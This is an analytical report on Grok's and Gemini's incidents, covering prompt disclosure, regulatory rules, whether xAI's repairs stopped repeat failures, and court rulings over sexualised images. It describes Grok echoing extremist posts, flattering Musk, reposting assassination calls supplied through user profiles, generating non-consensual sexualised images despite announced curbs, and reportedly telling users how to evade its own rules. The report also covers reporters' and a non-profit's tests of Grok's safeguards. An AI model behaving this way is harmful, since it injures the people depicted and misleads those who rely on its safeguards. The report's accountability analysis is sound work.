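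Even a random sample of 109 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points in either direction for a result of 50%, which is precise enough to establish a large majority. But people who say they want transparency may never read a template on GitHub, and the repository has mostly been useful to reporters, programmers and researchers. Ordinary users would get more from a notice in the chatbot that its instructions on a subject had changed, with a link to the old and new wording.

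The researchers also argue that users who can't see a prompt may mistake its effects for features of the model. This could easily have happened with Grok's February instruction about sources.

### Disclosure to regulators and government buyers

The European Union's code of practice for AI models takes a different approach, in which companies give their prompts to the regulator instead of the public. The Future of Life Institute quotes Measure 7.1 of its chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign the code have to explain in a "Model Report" how they intend a model to behave. The report has to include:

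1. The principles that the model should follow.
2. How the model should rank different principles and instructions.
3. The topics on which it should refuse instructions.
4. The system prompt.

The first three items would give the regulator a statement of what the company wants its instructions to achieve, which xAI's repository lacks. The regulator could compare that statement with Grok's instructions and answers. For example, if a company wrote that its model should treat sources evenly, it would need to explain an instruction to assume that the media are biased.

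But a report under Measure 7.1 doesn't have to include a history of edits. Grok's replies about South Africa lasted only a few hours, so a report written the month before would have contained the prompt without the edit that caused them. To investigate such an incident, a regulator would need the company's records of what text its servers loaded and when. Users and reporters would also learn nothing from a report that only the regulator could read.

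Another European law, the Digital Services Act, gives officials wider powers over large platforms such as X. Bekavac and Mayer explain that regulators can demand an explanation of how a platform recommends posts, and that approved researchers can request data that isn't public. The law doesn't mention source code, but it doesn't rule out access to it. These powers could cover Grok's role in X's feed, for which X has withheld the prompts. The European Commission has also opened a formal investigation into the risks of deploying Grok in the EU.

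Some governments also require companies that sell them AI to disclose system prompts, according to Neumann and colleagues. In the United States, new federal procurement rules followed a July 2025 presidential order against "woke AI". A buyer's right to see a prompt covers only the product it buys. Grok's business version ran without the public instructions when The New York Times tested it, so an agency that inspected that version would learn nothing about xAI's instructions for the bot on X.

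## Did earlier incidents prevent later ones?

In May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, along with stricter review and closer monitoring. Fifty-four days later, Grok praised Hitler on X. If a company has learned from a failure, it should be able to stop the same fault from causing another, so one can test whether xAI and Google learned by looking at what happened after each repair.

The cause of a later incident matters more than the number of incidents. If the online shop that charged twice for two-parcel orders later sends a customer the wrong shoes, that is little evidence of whether it learned from the double charge. In the table, "same" means the earlier cause returned. "Related" means the later incident shared part of the cause, for example because Grok again picked up text from the posts around it. "Different" means the incident had another cause, such as xAI's policy on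 pictures. Only incidents marked "same" or "related" count directly against the claim that xAI learned.

| Earlier incident | What xAI said or did | What came next | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Blamed an employee who had asked nobody; removed the line | May 2025: another edit gets round review | Same |
| May 2025 | Promised public prompts, stricter review and monitoring day and night | July 2025: a code update revives retired instructions, and Grok echoes hateful threads | Related |
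| July 2025 | Deleted the retired instructions, rebuilt the system, added tests and a block on hate speech | November 2025: extravagant praise of Musk | Probably related |
| July 2025 | As above | December 2025 and January 2026: sexualised images of real people | Different |
| July 2025 | As above | August 2026: Grok posts text from user profiles | Related |
| January 2026 | Restricted pictures of real people | January to March 2026: testers still get sexualised images | Same |

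### From February to July 2025

By xAI's account, one person changed Grok's live instructions without approval in February, and the same thing happened 80 days later. The company had a warning, since Nolan reported in February that the first edit had raised questions about bias and control. But Babuschkin announced no new safeguard when he explained the edit. xAI removed the bad line but apparently did not prevent further unapproved changes to the live instructions.

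xAI's May promises addressed the risk of an employee bypassing review, and the company hasn't blamed any later incident on that. In July, a code update brought back retired instructions, so stricter review of edits couldn't stop their return, and the public files didn't show them.

Monitoring should have helped more, but the instructions revived on the night of 7 July stayed active for 16 hours. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Three people working 40 hours each cover at most 120 of the 168 hours in a week, so a team of that size couldn't have kept someone watching at all times. However, xAI may have had separate staff for monitoring, and the worst replies may not have begun until the morning.

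### Praise for Musk and text from profiles

After the July failure, xAI said it had "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse", according to Engadget. Once Grok was back on X, it told a user that the bug had made it "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". In two later incidents, Grok again repeated or amplified what users gave it.

In November 2025, Grok ranked Musk above Isaac Newton and Jesus Christ. In hypothetical scenarios, it has also chosen to save him over large numbers of other people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* reports that users had deliberately provoked some of the praise, and that Musk blamed "adversarial prompting". He had given much the same explanation in July, when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". If he was right both times, Grok was still too compliant with users' prompts four months after the repair.

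Provocation by users may not fully explain Grok's praise of Musk. A bias in its training or prompt could also have contributed, and one user quoted by The Daily Dot joked that Musk had edited "the Elon settings". In July, xAI had told Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs, but a chatbot can follow that instruction and still flatter him. xAI could have tested for bias by asking Grok the same leading questions about Musk and other well-known businesspeople. If Grok praised them all equally, the more likely cause would be a tendency to go along with leading questions.

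In August 2026, users discovered that Grok would repeat an account's profile text word for word if asked. They put false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination in their profiles, and Grok posted them under its own name. X deleted much of the material and banned some of the accounts.

Grok called this a "prompt-injection glitch", but the user who asked had openly told it to repeat the profile texts. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* describes the trick as a classic example, although the profile texts it quotes were slogans and claims rather than instructions. Grok followed the user's request, and the fault was that nothing stopped the reply before it appeared on X.

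xAI's repairs of July 2025 were too narrow to prevent this. Deleting the instruction to match the tone of a post doesn't stop a bot from copying a profile on request. The instruction to distrust outside sources covered only questions about Grok itself, and the profiles were about Musk.

The most relevant safeguard was the block on hate speech that xAI announced on 8 July 2025 without giving details. A hate speech filter might not catch a threat such as a call to kill one named person, so xAI didn't necessarily break its promise. But it had known for a year that Grok could publish vile text supplied by strangers, and either it hadn't extended the check to threats or the check had failed. IBTimes UK found no formal statement from xAI about the August posts, so there is no stated remedy to compare with the next incident.

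### The images of December 2025 and January 2026

According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, Grok made image generation and editing available to all users in December 2025. People used it to undress others in photos with requests as simple as "remove her clothes". On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Grok had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" and a promise of urgent fixes.

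*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, of which some 23,000 appeared to depict children. That averages about 190 images a minute over the 11 days. Researchers at the company Copyleaks had at one point estimated about one a minute, but they counted only images made without consent, and the two estimates may not cover the same period. In a separate analysis of over 20,000 Grok images, the Paris non-profit AI Forensics found that more than half showed people in "minimal attire" and 2% showed people who appeared to be minors.

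The cause was different from those of 2025. xAI had marketed a "spicy mode", and its published prompt material included the line "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage. Virginia's lawyers quote both lines, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Jess Asato's lawyers also cite the first. In court, xAI has blamed malicious users, not an unapproved edit. The company therefore most likely chose a permissive policy and underestimated, or accepted, what people would do with it. It had corrected several instructions in 2025, but had not visibly reconsidered how permissive Grok should be.

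The images still suggest that xAI's testing was inadequate, unless xAI considered such results acceptable. After July, the company said it had added steps before each release, but a tester would have found the problem in a minute by uploading a photo of a colleague and typing "remove her clothes".

### How far the January restrictions went

xAI tightened the rules in stages. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) places the first limits in the week before 14 January, when the company announced broader measures. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes the announcement. Ofcom, the British media regulator, describes the later steps.

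| When (2026) | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Week before 14 January | Only paying subscribers can generate or edit images | Paying users could continue |
| 14 January | The Grok account on X stops editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for all users | The standalone app and website, according to Virginia |
| 14 January | Grok on X stops generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear | Countries where such pictures are legal |
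| January | Standalone Grok stops generating or showing real people in revealing clothing | Ofcom doesn't say whether this applied outside Britain |
| By October | Standalone Grok stops generating, showing or sharing pornographic images for people in Britain | Users elsewhere |

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with photos of themselves in ordinary clothes, and The Star published their report as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua. In 31 cases it did so despite a warning that the person in the photo was vulnerable, and in 17 after the reporter said the picture would be used to humiliate them.

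That failure rate is very high, but the round began on the day of the announcement, and xAI's lawyers later said the company had stringent safeguards in place from 20 January. The restrictions also did some good, as Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the same flood of images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The remaining problem was in the chatbot, where the public couldn't see the results.

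Stronger evidence came on 9 March, when Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit specialising in online abuse, got Grok to make a video of a real person in a sexualised context from a single uploaded photo, without any check that the person had consented. The test came seven weeks after the date the lawyers gave, so a delayed start can't explain the result. The video disproves the claim that the safeguards always worked, though one video can't show how often they failed.

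IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports on another investigation, from June. Hosted deepfakes are weaker evidence that xAI's restrictions failed than newly generated ones, because users could have made the hosted images before xAI introduced the restrictions.

### What regulators and courts have decided

Offlimits sent xAI and X a formal notice on 4 February because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. On 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop generating and distributing sexual images of people living in the Netherlands who have not explicitly consented, and to stop producing and distributing child sexual abuse material. It ordered X to stop offering Grok for as long as the violations continued.

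The court had to decide whether xAI had made it impossible for Grok to produce such images, as it claimed. On the day Offlimits made its video, xAI and X wrote to the organisation categorically denying that Grok could still do so. The judges held that the video raised reasonable doubt about the safeguards. They also found xAI's defence on child abuse images contradictory, because the company said both that Grok could no longer make them and that nobody could guarantee this completely.

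xAI's lawyers argued that the company shouldn't be punished for what malicious users did, as CNA's *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* reports. The court replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not the users are also liable. Each defendant that disobeys has to pay €100,000 a day. Anews' *Dutch court bans Grok from generating nonconsensual undressed images* (2026) gives a cap of €10 million, which a single defendant would reach after 100 days.

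Ofcom opened its investigation of X in January. By its October 2026 update, it had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X had met its duties, which include assessing the risk of illegal content. A gap in British law prevented Ofcom from investigating the images people made in standalone Grok, but xAI restricted that service after talks with the regulator. Ofcom also found that X had let some accounts see pornography without an age check, and X changed this. In Britain, at least, outside pressure led to changes that xAI's own measures of 14 January had not included.

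The European Commission's investigation, which also began in January, was still open in early December, according to Vergnolle. She examined X's three annual reports under the Digital Services Act, in which large platforms must assess the risks of their services, and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Such reports would be an obvious place to record what went wrong with Grok in 2025 and what the company had changed, so the omission is evidence of poor organisational memory, even if engineers at xAI kept better notes.

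Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia says X misled people in January about what the new restrictions would prevent. Investigators for its attorney general reported that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes told users how to get round them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. xAI says it acted promptly and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". In the British case brought by Jess Asato, it denies liability and argues that obviously fictitious images can't breach anyone's privacy.

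xAI has also gone to court itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that in July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. By November it had sued at least three users. It also challenged a Minnesota law that forbids companies to let people create realistic nude images of identifiable individuals. A lower court turned xAI down in September, but an appeals court blocked the law in early October, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). News.at's *US-Gericht stoppt KI-Nacktbild-Verbot nach Klage von Musks* adds that xAI described its safeguards against such images as strict. Blocking the law doesn't mean that the judges agreed.

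### Did Google's original problem come back?

Google's repair of Gemini could fail if the model again gave medieval kings implausible ethnicities, or if it returned to the stereotypes Google had tried to correct, such as drawing every CEO as a white man. Anyone checking the repair has to test for both in the same version of the model. If the kings are accurate and the CEOs varied, the rule that Raghavan stated in February 2024 is working, but if the CEOs all look alike, Google may have fixed the historical images by no longer correcting for stereotypes.

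A strong stereotype would show up in a small number of pictures. If a model drew a white man in half of its pictures of CEOs, the chance that 20 pictures would all show white men would be about one in a million.

Finding the cause would be much harder, because Google disclosed so little about the repair. Balestri's 2026 study of a later Gemini image model addresses only the stereotyping half of the question, and any bias in that model could come from its training or from a missing instruction. It remains unknown whether Google withdrew the instruction and, if so, whether that brought the original problem back.

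### Why a count of incidents can mislead

The best evidence that xAI learned something is that both edits it said had bypassed its approval process happened in the first three months of the period from February 2025 to November 2026. If they had been equally likely to fall at any time in those 21 months, the chance of both falling in the first three would be (3/21)², or about 2%. This suggests that stricter review worked, although such a pattern is easy to find when the period is chosen after seeing the events. xAI also stopped updating its public prompts in November 2025, so a later unapproved edit with less obvious effects than the one in May 2025 could have gone unnoticed.

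Outsiders notice some failures much more easily than others. Anyone on X can see a bad reply from the @grok bot, while a bad answer in a private chat becomes public only if the user shares it. Even then, others may not be able to confirm it. When users complained in 2026 that Grok was producing garbled text, TechCrunch couldn't reproduce the problem, according to Gizmodo.

The number of incidents also depends on how many people use the chatbot. If use doubles while the share of bad replies falls by half, the number of bad replies stays the same, and news coverage would not show the improvement. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok in the last quarter of 2025, but Gizmodo mentions reports that it was losing users in 2026. A drop in incidents could therefore partly reflect a smaller audience.

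xAI also replaced the model several times between February 2025 and August 2026, so a failure can return even if the company has kept every repair to the prompt. It can also disappear because the new model is better trained, without anyone having learned from the old incident.

Failures that a company prevents don't appear in the public record. Reviewers at xAI may have rejected a dozen lines like the one from February 2025 since then. xAI could disclose such prevented failures by publishing how many proposed edits its reviewers rejected and how many releases it held back because an old failure reappeared in a regression test.
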